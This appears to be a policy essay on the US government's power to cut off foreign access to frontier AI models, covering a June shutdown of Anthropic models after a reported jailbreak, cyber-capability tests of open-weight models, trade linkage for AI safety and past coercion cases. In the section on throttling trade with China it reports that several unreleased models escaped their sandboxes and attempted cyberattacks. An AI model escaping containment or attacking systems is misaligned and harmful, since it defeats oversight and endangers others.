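The safety worry was at least coherent. According to David Sacks, as reported by The Spectator Australia, Fable is Mythos with guardrails, and Anthropic itself had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon that governments should regulate. If so, a user who gets past the guardrails has Mythos, the restricted model. Anthropic's later tests suggest that this particular jailbreak unlocked very little, but officials did not have those results on 12 June.

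Christakis, who holds a chair in AI regulation at the University of Grenoble Alpes, had come to a similar view in June in *The Anthropic episode*, an opinion article for IAPP. He left open whether the government had a legitimate concern or had overreacted, but argued that either way nobody should read the incident as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. The sceptics are probably right about what happened in June.

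### Helberg's defence

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, gave the administration's account a month later. He leads Pax Silica, an American initiative to build AI supply chains without China. In an interview, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep AI lead* (Seth, 2026), he said that the US government did not want cyberattacks on its own or its allies' critical infrastructure. He added that it had gone through a process to find a sensible way of releasing the technology that was safe for infrastructure and the financial sector.

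The claim that allies benefited from the shutdown is hard to reconcile with how the order worked. The Commerce Department cut off allied banks and hospitals too, and American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. CEPA pointed out that the shutdown hurt cyber defenders, who protect the infrastructure Helberg was talking about. He may still be right about the motive, since officials in a hurry could have wanted to protect allies without thinking about what allied security teams would lose. But the Commerce Department, not the State Department, wrote the order, and its stated reason was the risk from military intelligence users in hostile countries.

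Helberg has also argued that countries gain little by trying to do without American AI. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, a post on a State Department newsletter, he criticises the United Nations for encouraging every country to own a minimum of computers, data and models. He imagines forty governments each paying for a national champion. All forty companies would copy the same existing product, in markets too small to support even one of them, while frontier technology kept advancing. He thinks countries should instead buy the best technology from partners they trust and build something new on top of it.

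Helberg's example is 5G. The United States had no national maker of the radios and base stations at the core of these mobile networks, so American companies bought them from allies and focused on the cloud, software and AI that run over the networks. The comparison depends on the supplier being reliable, and Helberg mentions neither the June shutdown nor any occasion on which an allied government switched off America's equipment. Reiners complains that Helberg never addresses why Europe wants digital sovereignty.

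The post gives a reason to expect restraint. Helberg predicts that American firms will be the only ones at the frontier and will keep its "fat margins", which depend on having customers, many of them abroad. An anxious ally might take the same prediction to mean that it will always be dependent on those firms.

### What a cut-off costs the United States

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, or roughly $180 million a day. The June order put only part of that at risk because it covered two models and left the older ones on sale. An order covering everything the company sells abroad would cost far more, and foreign customers would have little reason to sign long contracts afterwards.

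There is good evidence that this administration considers market share. Reiners notes that in 2025 it relaxed controls on selling Nvidia's chips to China, on the grounds that restricting sales would only drive Chinese buyers to their domestic supplier, Huawei. If that concern could soften restrictions on America's main rival, it ought to count for more with friendly countries. The risk of losing customers has grown since then. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

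Reiners does not list the less self-destructive means, but tariffs are an obvious one. A tariff raises prices for American buyers, but it also brings in revenue, which a cut-off does not, and officials can raise it a few points at a time. Still, a government that can use tariffs may also want the more self-destructive option of a cut-off, either to add pressure when a tariff has failed or to threaten a ministry that does not care about car exports.

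A bigger difficulty is that officials impose the cost but others bear it. Anthropic and its customers bore most of the loss in June, and the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic. The cost did not stop officials from acting, even though the jailbreak was probably minor. Reiners could answer that they acted in haste and reversed themselves within three weeks, once they saw the damage. But if officials can act before they have considered the cost, allies cannot rely on it to protect them.

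### Switching to open-weight models

Foreign customers are harder to coerce if they can get a model nearly as good elsewhere. On 16 July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by the end of the month. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested the model's hacking ability and reported the results a week later in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

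They used two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The worst outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours for a human expert. The average ExploitBench score for the American models comes from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

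| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks reaching arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" (of 32) | 17 | 28.5 |
| Attempts at "The Last Ones" completed | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best |

Kimi K3 was therefore well behind, although it beat the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, which scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the network attack on average. UK AISI and CAISI called these results preliminary because Kimi's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. The simulated network also had no active defenders.

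The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum ability, which customers of the public versions do not get. A foreign company that lost Fable 5 and switched to Kimi K3 would therefore give up less hacking skill than the table suggests, but a foreign security agency that lost Mythos 5 could lose nearly all of it.

Most customers are not buying hacking skill. Cloutier and colleagues judge that two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that produced Anthropic's revenue. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, found that Kimi K3 typically matched or trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on standard benchmarks, but suspected that Moonshot had tuned it to those benchmarks in a way that somewhat weakened its general ability. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot.) According to Mozilla's *The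 State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model in September was three points behind the closed leader on a widely used index, at 60% of the price. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but the index belongs to an independent firm, Artificial Analysis.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the newest comparison, dated 3 December, measures how much earlier a publicly available closed model had reached the score of each leading open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The leader, Fable 5.2, scored 368. A gap of three to six months would be a nuisance for a bank that uses a model to write software or answer letters, but it is hardly a reason for a country to change its tax law.

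Open models lag further behind closed ones on hacking than Kimi does in Raschka's comparison. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found open models 4 to 7 months behind in July, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* more recently measured a gap of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3. This gap matters more in security than elsewhere. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. A country shut out of the closed models would face those attackers without having had that time to prepare.

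No government can take back weights that a customer has already downloaded, but the customer still needs hardware to run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. A large bank could afford to buy those chips, but a small hospital would have to rent them, quite possibly from an American cloud company.

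Customers will also need later models. EconoTimes (2026), which covered the release in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, had reported in late November that American limits on advanced computing could delay the next models from Moonshot and from Z.ai, the maker of GLM. If so, Washington has some influence over how good the alternative is. European governments have also grown more suspicious of Chinese technology in recent years and may not want to depend on it. Reiners nevertheless thinks that cheap Chinese models may prove irresistible.

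### What customers learn from being cut off

Farrell and Newman warn that allies who feel endangered will leave American networks. Tech Policy Press' *The Open Internet Was Always American. Now It's a Weapon* similarly argues that much of the world tolerated America's central position in the internet because America used its power with relative restraint.

With AI models, a single order was enough to make governments look for alternatives. Four days after the June order, Nolan (2026) reported panic among politicians around the world and a rush towards AI under national control, in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Reiners sees the EU and Canada preparing to work together, partly to explore alternatives to American AI. These governments were reacting to an order that probably had nothing to do with them, so a deliberate threat would presumably frighten them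 more.

This restrains an official who cares about the next ten years, but it may not restrain one focused on the next ten weeks. Washington can cut off access in an evening, while allies would need years to build data centres and train models of their own. The June shutdown has also weakened the restraint. Allies are already looking for alternatives, so Washington has less goodwill to lose and may be tempted to use its leverage before they find them.

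### Drezner's sanctions paradox

Governments use economic pressure differently against friends and enemies. In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Daniel Drezner argued that countries use sanctions most often where sanctions achieve least. He explained this by how much conflict the two governments expect to have in future.

A government that expects many more disputes with an adversary will threaten it even when it stands to lose a lot itself, because weakening the adversary is itself a benefit. The adversary expects these disputes too, so it resists, since conceding now would weaken it in the next dispute and a reputation for giving in would attract more demands. Allies expect fewer disputes with each other. A government will usually threaten an ally only if the ally stands to lose much more than it does, but a threatened ally concedes more because it is less afraid that the concession will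 be used against it later.

Drezner's comparison of the two Koreas shows how differently an ally and an adversary responded to American pressure. In the 1970s, the United States pressed South Korea to give up its plan to buy a French plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. South Korea, which relied on American protection and loans, gave way. North Korea resisted American pressure in the early 1990s and agreed to freeze its nuclear programme only after Washington offered it inducements.

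The first half of this finding supports Reiners, because it implies that threats against Europe, Japan or Canada should be rare, but people who fear coercion can cite the other half, which implies that such threats would often work. Researchers also probably undercount threats against allies, because a threat may never enter anyone's data if the ally gives in after a private conversation.

The finding also assumes that allies continue to expect to get along. If European governments come to expect a new American demand every few months, Drezner's theory predicts that they will behave more like adversaries and concede less. It also predicts that Washington, expecting the same quarrels, will threaten them more readily. Coercion would then be more common but less successful, and hospitals and banks could still lose access during a failed attempt.

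### Threats that nobody carries out

The cost of a cut-off deters a government from carrying out a threat much more than from making one. As a hypothetical example, if cutting off an ally would cost the United States $10 billion, and officials think there is a 90% chance that the ally would give in first, the threat has an expected cost of $1 billion. Any concession worth more than about $1.1 billion would then justify making it. The more confident officials are that the ally will give in, the less the cost of a cut-off deters them from threatening one.

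The threat works only if the ally believes it, and a threat that would badly hurt the country making it is normally hard to believe. Before June, a European minister could have dismissed the idea that Washington would disable its own industry's best product. Washington has since done so over one reported jailbreak. A hasty decision by officials who misjudged the consequences may even make a later threat more convincing than a careful one would have.

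Officials also have much less damaging options than a shutdown, such as leaving one ally off the list of trusted partners for the next version of Mythos or delaying that ally's application. No product would disappear from the market and the developer would lose few sales, so Reiners's point about self-destruction has little force. Switching to open-weight models would also offer the ally little protection, since those models did worst at hacking. The sceptics make a strong case that the fear of a general cut-off of models like Fable 5 is exaggerated, but their case is much weaker for selective delays with models like Mythos.

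A power created for innocent reasons can also be used for other purposes later, as happened with SWIFT. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), summarising Rozenshtein, describes enormous government power over frontier AI without a coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use it. Even if officials used export controls in June only because they were in a hurry, their successors will inherit the precedent and know that a company will make commitments to get its models back.

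Reiners thinks the fear of a kill switch is overblown, but still wants the United States to reassure Europeans by guaranteeing their access to American AI. The EU has asked for such guarantees and has not received them. The reason may be that a firm promise could limit what officials can do in a real emergency. Reiners offers a less charitable explanation, that Washington wants its allies' loyalty while "reserving the right to leverage its dominance when convenient".

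## The case for tying trade to AI safety on purpose

Some researchers want governments to tie trade to AI safety openly, on terms written down in advance. They argue that a country that makes its developers test models and guard data centres bears the cost itself, while much of the benefit goes to foreigners whom a stolen or badly built model might have harmed. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) add, in a review of treaty proposals titled *International Agreements on AI Safety*, that competition between states could lead them to neglect safety. A government may therefore need another reason to adopt a strict standard, and trade can provide one.

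### How linkage can leave both sides better off

The economic case for issue linkage goes back to Tollison and Willett's *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (1979). Most well-known linkages of their day looked to them like attempts by strong countries to use their bargaining power on one subject to influence others. They added a second rationale, mutual interest, from the economic theory of exchange. Two governments that can't agree on either of two subjects alone may still gain from settling both together.

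Suppose country A makes frontier models and country B wants access to the newest one. A wants B to adopt a safety standard for B's developers and data centres. If B adopts the standard, A would gain 5 because it would face fewer attacks, and B would lose 2, even after counting its own gain in safety. If A grants access, B would gain 4 and A would lose 1, mostly from vetting B's users and accepting some risk of misuse.

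B would refuse a deal on the standard alone, because it would lose 2, and A would refuse a deal on access alone, because it would lose 1. If they link the two, A gains 5 − 1 = 4 and B gains 4 − 2 = 2. Neither country has made a threat, and if the talks fail, both are where they started.

Now suppose that B already has access, with no conditions, and that A dislikes B's tax on digital services. If B dropped the tax, B would lose 3 and A would gain 2. A threatens to cut off the model unless B drops the tax. A cut-off would make B lose 4 and A lose 1, since A's companies now have paying customers in B. B would rather lose 3 than 4, so it gives in. B ends up worse off than before the threat, and because A gains only 2, so do the two countries combined.

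| What happens | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| B adopts the safety standard | +5 | −2 |
| A grants new access | −1 | +4 |
| Both together (the exchange) | +4 | +2 |
| A withdraws existing access | −1 | −4 |
| B drops its digital tax to keep access (the threat) | +2 | −3 |

A demand to drop the digital tax can be part of a fair exchange, even though the tax has nothing to do with safety. If B had no access yet, A could offer access in return for B dropping the tax. B would gain 4 − 3 = 1 and A would gain 2 − 1 = 1. This offer differs from the threat only in its baseline. B is left at 0 if it refuses the offer, but at −4 if it refuses the threat.

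### How one demand too many can spoil a bargain

Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, studied what happens when negotiators add or remove issues. Adding an issue can create or widen a zone of possible agreement, the range of terms that both sides prefer to no deal. It can also give a powerful side a one-sided gain, or shrink the zone until no deal is possible.

The same numbers can produce the last of these results. If A insists on including the tax in the original bargain, B gains 4 from access but loses 2 on the standard and 3 on the tax, for a total of −1. B rejects the deal, and A loses a safety agreement worth 4 because it wanted a tax concession worth 2. Even a well-chosen package takes more work to negotiate. Sebenius warned of unintended complexity and unforeseen connections between issues, and Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International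 Negotiations*, note that early writers on linkage also stressed its transaction costs.

A could instead wait until B has signed and then demand the tax concession. Whether this works depends on whether B can take back its side of the deal. If B can repeal the safety standard, then by refusing it would lose 4 from losing access but save 2 from the repeal, a net loss of 2. It would lose 3 by conceding on the tax, so it refuses. If A then carried out its threat, it would lose the standard and some customers, which together are worth 6 to it.

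B has less protection if it cannot undo what it has done, for instance because it has already paid to rebuild its data centres. It would then give in to a later, unrelated demand and end up with 2 − 3 = −1 overall. A government that expects this will reject the original bargain, so anyone who wants to use linkage for safety has a strong reason to stop the supplier from making such demands.

### Shared knowledge, institutions and unequal power

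The political scientist Ernst Haas distinguished two kinds of linkage, tactical and substantive, in *Why Collaborate?* (1980). In a tactical linkage, a negotiator joins subjects that have no intellectual connection to extract something they could not get by negotiating on one subject alone. In a substantive linkage, the parties share knowledge of how the subjects affect each other. Linking model access to data-centre security is substantive, because thieves can steal a model from a badly guarded building, while linking it to a digital tax is only tactical.

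Substantive linkage is harder in AI than this example suggests, because experts agree less about AI than about burglary. Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluation as an immature science in which rewording a prompt can noticeably change a model's score. They also report an argument that a model that passes a test of dangerous abilities is not necessarily dangerous, though one that fails is probably safe in that respect. If two governments disagree about what a test result means, the weaker one may mistake an honest safety condition for a pretext.

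There are signs of common ground, even between rivals. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own evaluations for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said their results were similar to his company's.

Institutions can also make linkage work better. *Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave, 2010) cites Davis (2004), who found that linkage within global trade organisations sped up the opening of agricultural markets. Farmers in Japan and Europe had long blocked this, and a government negotiating over farm goods alone had few domestic allies against them. Once the same talks also covered industrial goods, manufacturers who wanted markets abroad had a reason to push for concessions on farming. The institution's rules made it credible that a deal on one would fail without a deal on the other. An AI agreement could similarly win the support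 of a country's banks and software companies, which want the newest models, against developers who dislike inspections.

Musgrave objects that most of this literature treats the negotiators as equals. He thinks the United States has often dealt with its allies more as if delivering an ultimatum. Between 1969 and 1972, President Richard Nixon sought limits on Japan's textile exports, against the advice of his own State Department and Council of Economic Advisers. He got them by linking textiles to the return of Okinawa, which American forces had occupied since 1945. The deal was formally an exchange, since Japan gained control of territory it did not hold, but a Japanese official who considered Okinawa Japan's own could reasonably have called it a ransom.

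Nixon had similar leverage over Taiwan and South Korea, whose textiles also threatened American producers, but he refused to link trade with security there. Having leverage was therefore not enough to make him use it. Musgrave attributes the difference to the president's control of the agenda, which lets a president block such a link as well as force one.

In Musgrave's formal model, the president proposes a package, and either Congress or the foreign government can veto it. A veto leaves existing policy in place, so no player ends up worse off than before. A government that can switch off a service is in a stronger position than this model allows, because it can change the existing situation by itself before negotiating.

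### The Montreal Protocol and climate clubs

Supporters of tying trade to AI safety can point to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a successful treaty in which governments agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Countries that stayed out could have taken over the business that members gave up. Members therefore agreed to stop buying CFCs from non-members, to stop selling CFCs to them at a later date, and to restrict trade in products containing the chemicals.

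Two other provisions made these measures easier to accept. A non-member could avoid the trade ban by showing that it met the treaty's limits, so the ban penalized polluting rather than failing to sign. Developing countries also got more time to comply and, from 1990, money from a special fund. China and India joined soon after the fund was agreed, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified. It is hard to tell how much the trade measures contributed to this success, since the fund, better science and new substitutes for CFCs all helped.

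The economist William Nordhaus modelled a similar arrangement for greenhouse gases in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Every country benefits when others cut emissions, whether or not it cuts its own, so each is tempted to leave the cuts to others. In his proposed club, members adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tested tariffs of up to 10%, letting regions join or leave according to their own interests.

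Without a tariff, the only stable clubs were ones whose members did very little. Small tariffs held together a large club that made substantial cuts, provided the carbon price was moderate. At a price of $25 a ton, a tariff of a few percent brought in nearly all the regions, but at $100 even a 10% tariff did not. The penalty has to exceed the cost of joining. In the invented example, a penalty of 3 would persuade B to accept a safety standard that costs it 2, but not one that costs it 5.

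Both schemes take away trade that outsiders already have, so they rest on threats as well as offers. Judged by the baseline alone, a country facing Nordhaus's tariff is in the same position as B when it faces a cut-off over its tax. The demands differ, however, because outsiders can escape the schemes' penalties by reducing the harm the schemes exist to prevent, and members have accepted the same obligation. Neither scheme is coercive under the definition of economic coercion used here, which requires an unrelated demand. But a poor country that cannot afford to comply may see little practical difference between these schemes and coercion.

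### Certifying countries

Robert Trager and colleagues applied this approach to AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They proposed an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify countries rather than companies or models. An inspector would check whether a country has adequate rules for AI developers and enforces them. They took the idea partly from civil aviation and the international body that reviews countries' defences against money laundering.

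Trade restrictions would give countries a reason to seek certification. Certified countries would ban imports of goods from uncertified ones if AI was part of the supply chain. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries. The organisation could make both restrictions a condition of certification, so each new member would make staying out more expensive for the remaining countries.

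Certifying countries avoids the difficult technical problem of certifying that an AI system is safe. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet do this. An inspector can more easily check that a country has a regulator with access to models and the power to stop a release. But a country could pass this inspection with rules that do little to prevent harm.

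The members would also have to decide which models the rules cover. Most treaty proposals base this on the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, including one of 10²⁴ from Trager and colleagues. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 times the Trager threshold. The rules would therefore easily cover frontier models, and members would mostly argue about smaller models and how often to raise the threshold.

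Belfield suggests using chips alone to enforce such a scheme. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. He models this on nuclear non-proliferation, where countries accept inspections in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. Chips may be easier to control than nuclear equipment. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, Belfield writes, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list. He concedes that the plan would make much less sense if better algorithms let developers build frontier models with far less hardware.

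A safety agreement that rewards countries with chips rather than model access also leaves the supplier with less leverage over them later, because installed chips keep working when the supplier stops selling. The countries would still depend on the supplier for repairs and newer generations of chips.

Goods that merely involve AI are a much worse basis for trade rules. A customs officer cannot tell by looking at a car part whether its maker used AI to design it. The Montreal Protocol's members faced the same difficulty with products made using CFCs but not containing them. They considered restricting trade in these products but decided it was not feasible. Because most industries now use AI, the import ban that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 could cover almost everything a country sells, leaving officials to choose where to enforce it. The export half of their proposal looks far more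 practical.

### Throttling trade with China

The most openly forceful form of linkage targets a rival. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of frontier AI after several unreleased models had broken out of their sandboxes, the closed environments where developers run them, and attempted cyberattacks over the internet. Supporters call such a slowdown "pacing". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses the word to mean controlling when developers in a country or worldwide build AI above a specified level of capability.

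Many American politicians worry that China would use a pause in AI development to overtake the United States. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium, and the American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argues that any American slowdown needs matching Chinese restraint. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one of the most demanding forms of agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research but leave current applications available.

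In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China, which is behind, will not sign an agreement that keeps it in second place permanently. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. The threat makes refusing worse for China. Suppose China would lose 3 units by slowing down. It would refuse if it lost nothing by doing so, but it would have a reason to sign if refusing led to trade restrictions that made it lose 5.

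This is a threat by any reasonable baseline, since China would lose trade it already has. But the demand concerns the risk itself, and the United States would have to slow down too. Throttling for this purpose is therefore more like Nordhaus's tariff than the threat over B's digital tax. It would become economic coercion in the sense used here if American negotiators also demanded, for example, that China buy more soybeans.

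Whether the threat would work is much less certain. Drezner found that adversaries resist economic pressure more than allies do, and recent trade history is also discouraging. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) notes that companies rerouted trade around American tariffs on China and that China retaliated with controls on rare earths, metals needed for many electronic products. If China can impose a similar loss in return, carrying out the threat would hurt the United States more than Washington first expected, and China has less reason to believe Washington would do it.

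Chinese commentators also distrust the motive. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese experts who said that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance. A threat to restrict trade would make this view more persuasive to people in Beijing who might otherwise support a slowdown for their own reasons.

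Other American writers put more weight on those reasons. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that an agreement needs mutual self-interest rather than trust. The Council on Foreign Relations is pessimistic about getting China to accept limits on its AI development, and points to the Cold War. American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantial on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, but within nine months they had agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban. Chinese leaders have had no comparable scare over AI. On this view, a serious accident would do more than a tariff to bring about an agreement, though governments can hardly base their policy on one.

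The United States could also reward China by easing export controls in return for safety commitments, but the Carnegie Endowment opposes any "chips for safety" deal. One difficulty with such a deal is that China would get the chips up front, while the United States would spend years checking whether China had kept its promises. Throttling avoids this difficulty because Washington can keep the restrictions until China complies.

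The AI Futures Project describes how the United States could begin without a reward or a threat, by slowing its own AI developers first. This would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to work with. It would not guarantee Chinese restraint, but it would let American negotiators ask China to do what the United States was already doing.

### Disguised protection and unrelated demands

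Critics can accept the argument in theory and still expect governments to abuse it. A safety standard can easily become disguised protection for a country's own industry. An American rule might, for example, require tests that only American laboratories offer, or security features that only American cloud companies have built. Foreign developers would then have to pay their competitors before they could sell. Governments already argue in trade disputes over whether security restrictions are genuine, and claims about AI risk are harder to check than most.

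The other danger is unrelated demands, and there is recent evidence of it in US controls on selling advanced AI chips to China. According to *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026), the Trump administration let the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD resume some sales in August 2025 if they gave the Treasury 15% of the revenue. Trump had lowered his demand from 20% after negotiating with Nvidia's chief executive. By December the administration had also approved sales of a more capable Nvidia chip, the H200.

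A payment to the Treasury does not make a chip in China less dangerous, and if the chips were safe enough to sell, there was no security reason to charge for them. This was not economic coercion, because the administration was bargaining with American companies, but it shows officials treating a security restriction as something they could sell. Critics fear the same would happen to a safety condition on trade.

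Supporters of linkage can reply that these abuses come from discretion, and that a good agreement gives officials little discretion. It should set out in advance what a country must do, and every requirement should reduce a named risk. The supplier's own companies should meet the same standard, so that a needlessly strict one would burden them too. Once a country qualifies, it should get access without another negotiation. The Montreal Protocol is a good precedent because non-members could avoid its trade restrictions by meeting its limits, without having to win anyone's favor.

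Published categories would help even without a treaty, because a country could compare its treatment with its neighbours'. When the Trump administration was replacing Biden's limits on chip exports, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued for keeping a system of country tiers, with better treatment for partners such as India, Israel and Poland, rather than relying on separate deals. Tiers can still be unfair, and Carnegie itself wanted to use chips as leverage.

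An outside body such as the one Trager and colleagues proposed would go further, since the country that controls the models would no longer decide alone who had met the standard. Such a body is also the hardest part to achieve. The hypothetical country A does better in the long run if it gives up the power to make unrelated demands, because other countries will then trust it enough to sign safety agreements. But its officials may not look that far ahead.

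The current American review would need large changes before it could support linkage of this kind. The framework was still secret in the autumn, so a foreign government that wanted to qualify for access by improving its safety rules would not have known which improvements counted. On chips, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a US choice between deal-making with China and strict enforcement, and predicts an outcome somewhere between the two. That outcome would leave officials considerable room to bargain.

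## Whether other safety and security reviews have been used in trade bargaining

Governments already hold powers that resemble model review. They certify aircraft, approve mergers and license exports, and in each case an official can stop a sale to protect a public good such as safety or fair competition. Leaders' past use of these powers in trade disputes is better evidence about model review than theory is, although most of the well-known cases involve Donald Trump and China.

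### Canadian aircraft and the Gulfstream approvals

Aviation authorities certify that aircraft designs are safe. The country where a company designs a plane certifies it first (Lampert and Shepardson, 2026, *Transport Canada certifies Gulfstream G700 and G800 jets after Trump spat*). Other countries usually validate that decision, but they may refuse or ask for more data. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is therefore the first to certify jets from Gulfstream, an American maker of business aircraft, and Transport Canada is the first to certify those from Gulfstream's Montreal rival, Bombardier.

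Canada was slow to accept four Gulfstream models that the FAA had certified between 2018 and 2025. In The Canadian Press' *Fact File* (2026), John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, says Transport Canada feared that the jets' fuel systems could freeze in extreme cold. The FAA had not settled the question either. According to Narcity's *Canada just approved US-made jets under threat of massive new tariffs*, it had certified the two largest models only conditionally, giving Gulfstream until the end of 2026 to prove that they worked properly when ice might form in the fuel.

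On 29 January 2026, Trump announced on social media that he was decertifying Bombardier's Global Express jets and all other Canadian-made aircraft until Canada approved the Gulfstreams. He also threatened a 50% tariff on Canadian aircraft. A week earlier, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had condemned economic coercion by great powers in a speech at Davos (Price and Gillies, 2026, *Trump expands trade war with Canada, threatening 50% aircraft tariff*).

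The threat meets all three parts of the test for coercion. Trump stated his demand publicly and said relief depended on it, and approving Gulfstream jets would not have made Bombardier jets any safer. White House officials later said the ban would cover only new aircraft, which made it even harder to defend as a safety measure, since a new plane is no more dangerous than an identical one already in service. The FAA apparently has no power to revoke a certificate for economic reasons, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump threatens Canada with aircraft tariffs, decertification over Gulfstream approvals* (2026).

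The head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, nevertheless supported the president. Bloomberg's *FAA Backs Trump's Attacks on Canada Over Airplane Certifications* (2026) quoted him as wanting "a level playing field" and reported that he said he expected other countries to accept the agency's certifications. Transport Canada certified two of the Gulfstream models in mid-February and the other two on 23 February. Canada's transport minister, Steven MacKinnon, denied that American pressure had influenced the approvals, but Gradek thinks the threat changed Transport Canada's position.

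The timing supports Gradek's view. The FAA had certified the oldest of these jets more than seven years earlier, and Canada approved all four within four weeks of the threat, while Gulfstream still had to give the FAA its proof on icing. It is harder to tell whether the threat of decertification or the threat of a 50% tariff worked. The FAA never decertified anything, and the tariff threat might have been enough by itself.

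Canada's concession did not protect it for long. Trade talks collapsed in August, and on 7 September Trump wrote that Bombardier could no longer sell in the United States because its products weren't good enough. He also complained that Canada had blocked Gulfstream, although Canada had approved the company's jets more than six months earlier. This time his demand was openly commercial. Xinhua's *Trump threatens to bar Canada's Bombardier jets from U.S. market* (2026) quotes him as saying that companies wanting the American market "must build here".

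Aviation experts worried about the effect on safety regulation everywhere. Airline officials told Khaleej Times that decertifying planes for economic reasons would give other countries a powerful weapon. A specialist quoted in CFJC Today's *Experts question U.S. president's threat to decertify new Canadian planes* called it a dangerous precedent. Trust between the U.S. and Canadian regulators had already weakened. Gradek says Canada used to rubber-stamp planes that the FAA had approved, but stopped after two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed in 2018 and 2019. Trump accused Canada of using its own safety review to protect Bombardier, which Gradek disputes.

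### ZTE and Qualcomm in 2018

In the spring of 2018, at the start of Trump's first trade war with China, each government held a decision that the other wanted.

The American decision concerned ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. In 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty to violating export controls, which are meant to keep American technology from hostile states, by shipping such technology to Iran. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff responsible, and banned American companies from supplying it for seven years. ZTE relied on American chips and software, and within a month it had stopped its main operations.

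On 13 May, Trump wrote on Twitter that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, were working to get ZTE back into business because too many Chinese jobs had been lost. The next day he linked the reprieve to the larger trade deal he was negotiating. Neither government published what China would give in return, though American newspapers reported that negotiators were discussing Chinese tariffs on farm goods.

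ZTE got its reprieve in July, after agreeing to pay a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept compliance monitors chosen by the United States. These terms related to the offence, since outside monitors make smuggling harder. Trump got a stricter settlement than the one ZTE had broken, but he also showed Beijing that a president could lift a penalty for lawbreaking as a favour during trade talks.

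Many members of Congress were angry. In June, the Senate voted 85 to 10 for a defence bill that would have restored the ban, but the final version left it out. Trump signed the bill in August, a few weeks after he had used the Commerce Department's export control power in bargaining. The bill included the Export Control Reform Act, which gave the department a permanent legal basis for that power and is still the statute it relies on.

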